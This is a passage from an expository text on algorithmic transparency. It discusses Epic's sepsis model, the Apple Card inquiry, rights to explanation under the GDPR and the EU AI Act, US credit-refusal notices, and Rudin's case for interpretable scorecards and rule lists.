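Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software in many American hospitals, offered a model that regularly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

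They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, within the range that Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

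| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight alerts were false alarms, but it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic replied that the study did not account for the tuning hospitals do before switching the model on. Wong and colleagues used past records, so they did not establish whether the alerts or the missed cases harmed anyone. Staff who get so many false alarms may stop responding to alerts, or they may relax when no alert comes.

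The model was a form of logistic regression, the method behind many scorecards. Hospital statisticians could easily have understood it if Epic had let them see it, so this was another case of secrecy. But they did not strictly need to see it to find the problem, which Wong and colleagues exposed by comparing scores with outcomes. Any large hospital could have done the same before relying on the alerts.

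Seeing the model would still have helped them design a better test. The health news site STAT reported that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A model with that input can look accurate because its scores reflect what the doctor already suspects. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful, the AUC was 0.53, hardly better than chance.

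### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Steve Wozniak, one of Apple's founders, described a similar gap in his household. By Heinemeier Hansson's account, customer service staff attributed the difference to the algorithm but could not explain it. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

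The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. It had analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New York residents and concluded that women and men with similar credit records generally got similar results. The bank could give a reason for each decision the department asked about, such as a person's income, debts or credit history. Part of the problem was that couples assumed sharing a household budget meant sharing a credit record. A person who is only an authorised user on a partner's card may have much less credit history.

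The finding covers only what the law forbids, and it rests on comparing people with similar credit records, so it does not address whether women have thinner records because of how lenders treated them in the past. But the regulator had far better evidence than the complainants on the question they raised, and did not confirm their suspicion.

Opacity caused a larger share of the harm here than in the Dutch or Australian cases, although the harm itself was much smaller. The bank had reasons for its decisions but did not explain them to customers, and the department criticised it for poor transparency and customer service. For 16 months, customers suspected discrimination and the bank was under investigation. If the bank had given Heinemeier Hansson's wife two sentences about her credit history on the first day, there might never have been an inquiry, and she would not have needed to see the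 model.

### Is opacity a defect even when a system is accurate?

The Apple Card customers wanted an explanation as well as a correct credit limit. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that opacity is a defect "regardless of the system's measured accuracy". Abiri uses the sociological sense of legitimacy, in which power is legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities give reasons they can understand. Without reasons, people cannot tell a correct decision from an arbitrary one, and making the system more accurate doesn't help because they can't see the accuracy.

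This fits the Apple Card well, but if legitimacy depends on what people believe, a bank could create it with a convincing letter that has nothing to do with the real decision. Miriam's third lender, whose language model writes fluent reasons on request, could do so easily. Abiri also cites a stricter version by the philosopher Seth Lazar, in which the people who run such systems must give the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to determine whether they are governed legitimately. False reasons would not meet that standard, which seems the better basis for regulation, although someone then has to check that the reasons are true.

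Neither version requires anyone to explain every output. Where an operator cannot explain individual decisions, Abiri would accept substitutes: stable published principles on what the system is for and what it will not do, short letters giving reasons for important decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. Impartial review would have helped many Dutch parents more than a diagram of the model, but the review has to be genuine. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), the parliamentary report on the affair found that judges had also failed to protect individual citizens.

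### Medicines and human judgement are opaque too

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against demanding explanations in a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies moods in bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because they have seen them work. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or wrong, so a persuasive explanation can be more dangerous than none. He concludes that hospitals should judge a diagnostic system mainly by carefully testing its accuracy and reliability, and that a rule favouring explainable systems could lead to more deaths if those systems are less accurate.

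In medicine, a harmful treatment can have a clear and plausible explanation. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because irregular heartbeats predict sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. In a randomised trial of two of the drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

People are not very transparent either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings and none mentioned the position. A loan officer's stated reasons for refusing Miriam might be no more faithful than a language model's.

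One reply is that medicines earn this trust through a system of testing that most algorithms never go through. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) points out that drug regulators built up clinical trials, phased approval, disclosure duties, monitoring after sale and compensation, rather than requiring a full causal account. By contrast, hundreds of hospitals had Epic's sepsis model before an independent team published a large test of it. London can accept this, since he also asks for rigorous testing, so the sepsis case counts more against the vendor and its customers than against him.

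Such test results are also harder to keep up to date for a model than for a drug. An aspirin tablet is the same in Michigan as in Texas and will be the same next year. A model's performance can drift over time, and it also depends on the local patients and how doctors record their work. Hospitals would have to repeat the test at each site and after each important change, which is possible but expensive. An operator who knows what a model relies on has a better idea of when a new test is needed.

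The more serious difficulty is that London's argument is about medicine, where doctor and patient want the same outcome and can usually see whether it happened. Researchers can count deaths in a trial, but no trial can determine whether nationality ought to count against a parent who applies for childcare benefit, and a more accurate model would not have made that acceptable. Patients can also refuse a drug or stop taking it, while a family that depends on a benefit cannot go to another tax office. London's position is strong for a system that reads scans, provided somebody has tested it where it will be used, but much weaker for a system that an authority uses to judge people under a law.

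The comparison with human judgement also overlooks that other people can question a human decision-maker and check the answers. The officials who searched for Ghanaian applicants may have been as unaware of their real motives as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. But in November 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath, compared their answers with one another and with the documents, and a month later published a report that brought down the government.

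## What must a person be told about an automated decision?

If a bank refuses Miriam a loan, she can write to ask why, and what the bank must tell her depends on where she lives. European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but the right is written in general terms that courts are still interpreting. American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, but that duty covers a much narrower range of decisions.

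### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still decide this way if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

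Article 15(1)(h) adds that people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" for such decisions only in its preamble, which guides judges but creates no rights by itself.

The word "solely" also left a gap. A credit bureau could say it had only calculated a number, and the bank could say its own staff had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, a bureau's score now itself counts as an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it. Miriam can therefore demand an explanation from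 the bureau even if a bank employee signed the refusal.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice considered how good the explanation must be. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The firm went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it owed her nothing beyond what it had already told her, which was that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that CK could not work out from this how the firm had arrived at her score.

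The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told CK nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what information she would need. The expert listed the personal data the firm had used, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. This is close to SCHUFA's published table with one person's points filled in. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

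She had good reason to check, because the information the firm sent her indicated very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. The Vienna court observed that the right would be useless if firms could satisfy it with incorrect information, and asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" required.

### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain, briefly and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person should understand how the organisation used the data. The organisation must give this explanation even if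 its system is complicated. The judges reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest decisions, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for them.

Handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail does not meet this test, because neither is concise or easy to understand. Miriam's second lender could not satisfy the GDPR by sending her a printout of 7,500 questions. For credit profiles, the judges suggested that it may be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term. The judges left the Vienna court to decide whether one would be enough for CK.

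An opaque model can pass the suggested test as long as somebody can query it. The second lender can change four inquiries to two, run the model again and report that Miriam would have got the loan, all without following the calculation. An operator with only query access could do the same. It is debatable whether such a statement describes the "procedure and principles", because Miriam learns from it how the output responds to one input but little about why.

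The words "actually applied" are stricter, and in effect they legally require an explanation to be faithful. Miriam's third lender could not rely on a fluent paragraph from its language model that gave her new credit card as the reason if the card had played no part in the decision. Likewise, if the Vienna court found that the profile behind the refusal differed from the result CK had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had produced the profile actually used.

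The judges gave less guidance on how CK could verify the explanation. They pointed out that she has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct, but they did not say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself. The expert's list of other people's scores was meant to let her do that. The judges dealt with that kind of material together with trade secrets.

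### Trade secrets

Under EU law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because few people know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A credit bureau's formula can easily qualify. The GDPR's preamble says that a person's access to their data should not harm trade secrets, but that protecting those secrets should not mean withholding all information from the person.

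Austria's data protection law generally ruled out access when it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a country cannot settle the question in advance. An organisation that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

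This solves part of the problem that Kroll and colleagues tried to solve with cryptography. Someone outside the firm can check that the explanation matches the real calculation, without competitors seeing the formula. But the check depends heavily on the authority's competence. The Vienna judges needed an expert to tell them what to ask for, and a small authority with thousands of complaints may not be able to hire one each time.

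American courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Eric Loomis's prison sentence even though the sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS risk score and the company that made the tool would not reveal how it weighted the factors behind the score. The court thought it was enough that Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire and that judges would receive written warnings about the tool's limits. Under the European approach, a judge would at least have looked at the weights before deciding whether Loomis could see them.

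Counterfactual explanations reduce the conflict because a firm can tell a person what would have changed their result without revealing much of its formula. But a competitor could start to reconstruct the model from enough of these explanations, so firms will probably want to limit how many each person may request.

CK won, but more than five years passed between the first court's finding that the firm had broken the law and the ruling on what the firm had to do about it. A right that takes this long to enforce is of little practical use to someone who needs a phone.

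### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right still depends on the decision being automated. If a caseworker really considers each file and uses a model only for advice, the decision may fall outside Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is meant for such cases. It applies when an operator bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, school admissions, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The credit category leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, and Article 86 excludes systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure.

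A person has the right to obtain from the operator "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so Miriam would normally use the GDPR against a bureau whose score had decided her application.

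Wendehorst and Dorffner trace Article 86 to a late amendment by the European Parliament. Neither the Commission's draft nor the member states' common position contained anything like it. Wendehorst and Dorffner concede that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for the article, but argue that lawmakers must have meant it to add something. They conclude that it covers any use of a system that by its nature can substantially influence the outcome. On that reading, the Dutch parents could have asked what part the risk model had played in holding up their money, even though staff decided their cases.

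The AI Act exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it does only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task, and poses no significant risk. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), an article for a law firm, the provider makes this assessment itself. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that a provider's valid exemption also removes the right to an explanation. An operator, however, could not avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it had used a high-risk system only for something minor. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system either, since the Commission's draft guidelines, as Kowalski reports, treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk.

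The wording of Article 86 leaves open how detailed the explanation must be. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the standard from CK's case also applies to Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both exist to let people defend their rights. It also wants operators to explain important decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse. BEUC campaigned for Article 86 and would naturally read it broadly, but its argument from purpose is good. However, Article 86 requires the "main elements of the decision taken", and a bank might try to meet this by listing its own grounds and adding that a model supplied a score, without explaining where the score came from.

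### Did the delay to the AI Act postpone Article 86?

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of these rules. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

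| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act in general | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses such as credit, hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's version of the amended text, does not mark it as changed. Before the amendments, artificialintelligenceact.eu listed 2 August 2026 as Article 86's starting date. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general date stayed the same except for provisions with their own dates. Article 86 has no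 such date, so, read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

The Article 86 right to an explanation may apply to almost no systems yet, though. It covers only high-risk systems, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An operator could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

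The second obstacle looks harder to get around. Under the amended Article 111, the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start in December 2027 only if the design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers every credit model in use in late 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private operators have no such deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that selling one unit in time protects later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

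Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that a hiring system sold before the deadline might stay outside the law indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). She was describing the plans as they stood before the final vote, but the final text kept the exemption. This gives companies a reason to sell systems early and then change them as little as possible, which could make a model's behaviour more stable but leave its faults in place.

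For now, the GDPR is the law that someone like Miriam can use with confidence, though it could change too. According to Kowalski, a separate proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a 1974 American law against discrimination in lending. Congress added a duty to give reasons in 1976. A lender that turns down a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The duty is the same whether the decision came from a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model, so nobody has to prove that the decision was fully automated.

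Under Regulation B, which implements the law, a lender may not simply say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score. It must name the principal reasons for its decision, and the official commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must give its actual reasons, even if the applicant will not see how they relate to repaying a loan. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

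Naming the principal reasons sounds simple, but it requires a choice even for a scorecard. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average among all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose Miriam applies in Ohio, and the lender's scorecard gives these invented figures:

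| Factor | Miriam's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent inquiries | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| Age of newest credit card | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 35 | 52 |

On the first method, her shortfalls are 45 points for inquiries, 30 for her new card and 25 for her address, so a lender that gives two reasons would name the inquiries and the card. On the second, they are 40, 50 and 42, so it would name the card and the address. The lender could honestly and lawfully send either letter, but the two would lead her to fix different things. This happens even with a model that anyone can add up by hand. The boosted trees have no separate points to compare, so the lender needs a post hoc method to produce the shortfalls at all.

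In a May 2022 circular on such models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders relying on one must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau said that lenders may not just pick the closest match from the checklist of common reasons on its own sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, for instance, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the kind of business.

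The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders lost a clear official warning, but the duty remains because Congress put it in the statute and Regulation B spells it out. Neither makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. Applicants can also sue without the bureau's help, and a court may award an individual up to $10,000 in punitive damages on top of any actual loss. A lender could now argue in court that a rough approximation is good enough, but it would have to explain how an inaccurate reason meets the requirement to be specific.

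### Colorado's change of approach

US federal law imposes no comparable duty to give specific reasons for most decisions about jobs, housing or insurance. Colorado tried to fill the gap in 2024 with SB 24-205, which covered important decisions in all these fields. It would have required providers and operators to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. Operators would also have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and give people the main reasons for decisions that went against them.

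The state postponed that law, then replaced it in 2026 with SB 26-189. The new law drops the system-wide duties and instead requires the organisation to give the individual an explanation within 30 days. It takes effect in January 2027, so it is not yet clear how specific the explanation must be in practice.

The change can make it harder to predict where a system will fail. Suppose a Colorado employer screens applicants with a system like Patterned, which is wrong about everyone who is self-employed. A yearly assessment that compared groups would probably have caught this. Under the new law, each rejected applicant gets a letter. Every letter may be accurate, but the applicants don't know one another, and no one has to compare the letters. An assessment, however, would not have shown applicants what to correct or dispute. Colorado's first law required both assessments and letters, and companies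 complained about the cost.

### What the explanations let people predict

A counterfactual explanation implies a forecast, but the forecast may not hold because the explanation describes a past decision with everything else unchanged. If the bank tells Miriam that she would have got the loan with two inquiries instead of four, she can wait for two to drop off her record and apply again. By then, her credit card will be older, her income may have changed, and the bank may have retrained the model. CK's case does not oblige a lender to honour what its explanation implied.

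The forecast also applies only to her. She learns even less from the American notice, which lists a factor but not how much improvement would be enough. She can often guess whether a higher or lower value would help, since few people would think that more inquiries help, but a factor such as the age of her car could count either way.

Explanations are better at exposing faults than at helping people plan. If Patterned rejected a self-employed tenant and the office wrote to tell him that he would have qualified as an employee, he would see the problem at once. He could take the letter to a regulator, which could then predict the same error for every other self-employed claimant. BEUC wants the Commission's guidelines to make this the standard process: people would first ask for an explanation, then complain to the authorities if it revealed a possible breach. This process would not help with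 Scattered, because each letter would point to something different.

Regulators would learn more if organisations had to keep the explanations and publish counts of the reasons given. A sudden jump in refusals for "length of residence" might reveal drift, or a fault in an update, before many people complain. The GDPR's right of access and the American notice both provide the explanation to one person, and neither requires anyone to compile the explanations.

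### Explaining a system someone else built

An organisation can meet these duties only if it knows how the decision was made. The phone company that turned CK down had bought an assessment from Dun & Bradstreet and would have had little to tell her beyond the result. The SCHUFA ruling helps because it puts the duty on the bureau, which has the formula. Article 86 instead puts the duty on the operator, which may only partly understand a system it bought, as the British survey of financial firms showed.

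The AI Act requires providers to give operators the information they need to interpret a system's output, and requires operators to tell people when a high-risk system is used on them. Both duties are in the part of Chapter III that the EU postponed. Until December 2027, an operator may therefore have to explain a system without any right under the Act to the provider's help, and the people affected may not know that the system was used on them. Operators can demand the information in their contracts if they raise it before signing and are large enough to insist.

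American lenders have long had a milder form of this problem. Companies that sell credit scores usually send a few standard reason codes with each score, and the lender copies them into its letter. The lender remains responsible for the letter's accuracy but often cannot check whether the codes reflect what lowered the score.

Even a firm that owns its model can say which principles it "actually applied" only if it kept the data it used and the version of the model that was running on the day of the decision. A lender that retrains its boosted trees every month and saves only the latest version cannot rerun an application from last spring. If the lender uses a language model that picks its words at random, even a perfect copy would not be enough. The lender could run Miriam's file 100 times and report that the model approved it 70 times, or 90 times with two fewer inquiries. Those results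 would show how the model tends to treat her file, but not why it rejected her when it made the actual decision.

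## Can operators use models simple enough to read?

A lender that scores applicants from a one-page table avoids most of these problems. It can file the table with Miriam's answers and recalculate her score in ten years. Such a table is an interpretable model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for years that operators should use such models for high-stakes decisions wherever they can. How often that is possible depends largely on how much accuracy they would lose.

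### How readable models reach an output

A scorecard adds up points. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the case decides it. A single decision tree can also be short enough to read, unlike the second lender's 500 trees. Trees and rule lists can handle combinations, such as counting inquiries only against new customers, whereas a scorecard must assign the same points for a given number of inquiries to every customer.

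A generalised additive model (GAM) also adds, but it uses a curve for each input instead of a few fixed points. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the standard form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that an applicant repays, and β₀ is a starting value. Each f is a curve the computer learns for one input. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the curves' values can sensibly be added. For yes-or-no outcomes, g is usually ln(p / (1 − p)), as in logistic regression. A reviewer can print and inspect each curve separately. If every curve moves only in whole-number steps, the GAM is a scorecard.

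In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model (GAM) to the records of pneumonia patients, and asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. This was because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home might have sent away some of the patients most at risk. The researchers could predict this failure from the asthma term alone, before the model had harmed anyone.

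### Working through a scorecard by hand

Rudin, Chen and colleagues reproduce a scorecard for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which a sleeper's airway repeatedly closes. A clinic tests anyone who scores more than 1.

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
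| Female | −6 |

Ingrid, an invented patient, is 59 and has high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32. She scores 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, so the clinic doesn't test her. When she turns 60, she will score 4, and the clinic will test her. A 59-year-old man with the same blood pressure and body mass index scores 6.

An examiner can check how the scorecard treats every kind of patient. Two age groups, two blood pressure groups, three weight groups and two sexes make 24 kinds, which fit on a sheet of paper. The scorecard sends 11 of the 12 kinds of men for a test, but only 5 of the 12 kinds of women. It never sends a woman under 60 with normal blood pressure, however heavy she is. The examiner can ask a sleep specialist whether that is sensible before the clinic sees any patients. The examiner would still need medical records to find out how many sick women the scorecard misses.

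Even with this scorecard, people can disagree about the reasons for a result. A man of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 42 scores 12, but his age, blood pressure or weight would each have been enough on its own. *No silver bullet*, a paper on formal methods of explanation, argues that interpretable models must be explained too, and points out that nobody has rigorously defined what an interpretable model is.

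### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) argues that if a post hoc explanation always matched the black box, it would be a full account of what the model computes, and the operator could use the explanation instead. An explanation that doesn't always match must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody who receives an explanation can tell whether theirs is wrong.

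The argument works well against a simple model meant to stand in for the whole black box, but it is weaker against a narrow statement about one case. The second lender's statement that two inquiries would have got Miriam the loan can be entirely true even though it is far from a full account.

Rudin replies that such statements don't help people combine a score with facts the model never received. For example, COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, doesn't factor in how serious the current charge is. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission and allow for it.

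She also argues that readable models can make a whole project more accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again, a benefit that comparing algorithms on fixed data doesn't measure.

### Three rules against COMPAS

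Rudin's main example is a rule list that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

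share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where the user chooses λ, the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.005, a rule earns its place only if it removes at least half a percentage point of error. The program can prove that no other list of the permitted kind does better on the training data.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares such lists with COMPAS, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. Over ten rounds of testing, the lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between rounds. Both had much higher false-alarm rates for black people than for white people, so making the model readable did not remove that disparity.

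The rule list needs few inputs, which leaves less room for data-entry mistakes than COMPAS, which needs more than 130. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent, in a form with 130 answers, and about 3 per cent in a form with three.

Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and according to Rudin, its documentation suggests that it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison with the rule list therefore shows that courts could replace a secret model, but it doesn't establish whether a simple model can match a complex one.

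### How much accuracy do readable models lose on tables of data?

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO helped to set a contest to explain black-box models of loan default. The organisers didn't expect anyone to find a readable model that was just as accurate. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these results on the contest data:

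| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Additive model in two layers | 73.8% |
| Single tree with seven endpoints | about 72% |

The first four figures each vary by about two points between test samples, so the contest data give no reason to prefer the black boxes. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off either.

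Larger benchmarks are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The explainable boosting machine, a popular GAM, reached 1,292 at its best setting, against 1,532 for a boosted-tree program and 1,569 for the leading neural network. The boosted trees should therefore beat the GAM on about four datasets in five. *TabArena* also compares the methods' errors. On average, the best method on each dataset had 14.4 per cent less error than the GAM and 8.3 per cent less than the boosted trees.

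Black-box models have improved since then. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, so they can make predictions from a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (November 2026) reports that one such model, Kumo-Tabular, won 95 per cent of its comparisons with 98 other methods. The gap between black-box and readable models has grown unless readable models have improved as quickly.

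The gap also varies greatly between problems. *XNNTab* (2025) scores models from 0 to 1, giving each possible answer equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.70 and boosted trees 0.72. On another, they scored 0.36 and 0.97, but a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.93. An operator who tried only logistic regression there would have wrongly concluded that the problem needed a black box. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no reliable way to tell beforehand which would do best on a yes-or-no problem, so operators have to try several.

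Some researchers now use a foundation model to build a readable one. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses a foundation model to pick out past cases similar to the new one, then fits a simple weighted sum for that case alone. Across 386 evaluations, the method came within 1.1 percentage points of a leading foundation model. Miriam could check the addition on her own card exactly. But her neighbour's card would have different weights, and Miriam couldn't predict her own card for next year, because the choice of similar cases remains a black box.

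A loss of 1.1 points may be acceptable in exchange for a model that people can check, but a bank that decides 100,000 applications could make 1,100 more mistakes. In medicine, such a loss may lead to more deaths, as London warned.

### Images and text

A single pixel or word means little, so nobody can write a useful scorecard for an X-ray. For images, Rudin adds a layer of prototypes, which are typical parts of training pictures, to a neural network. To identify a bird, the network compares the bird's head with a prototypical sparrow's head, its throat with a sparrow's throat and so on, and adds up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they come from.

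A person can see which parts of the images the neural network matched, but not how it computed their similarity. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image compression people hardly notice could change which parts the network treated as similar. An examiner who trusted the matching pictures would not have predicted this change.

The case for simple models is even weaker for text. A model that counts words can sort spam reasonably well, and a person can follow its whole calculation. But no one has built a model that is this easy to follow and can summarise a medical file or answer a tenant's letter as well as a large language model.

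### Why so many models fit the same data

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The FICO contest data show it clearly. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much each model's error rose:

| Model | Outside risk estimate | Inquiries in the last six months | Share of credit limit in use |
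|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive model in two layers | 1% | 8% | 0% |

These models are almost equally accurate, but Miriam's four inquiries would matter much more to the third than to the others.

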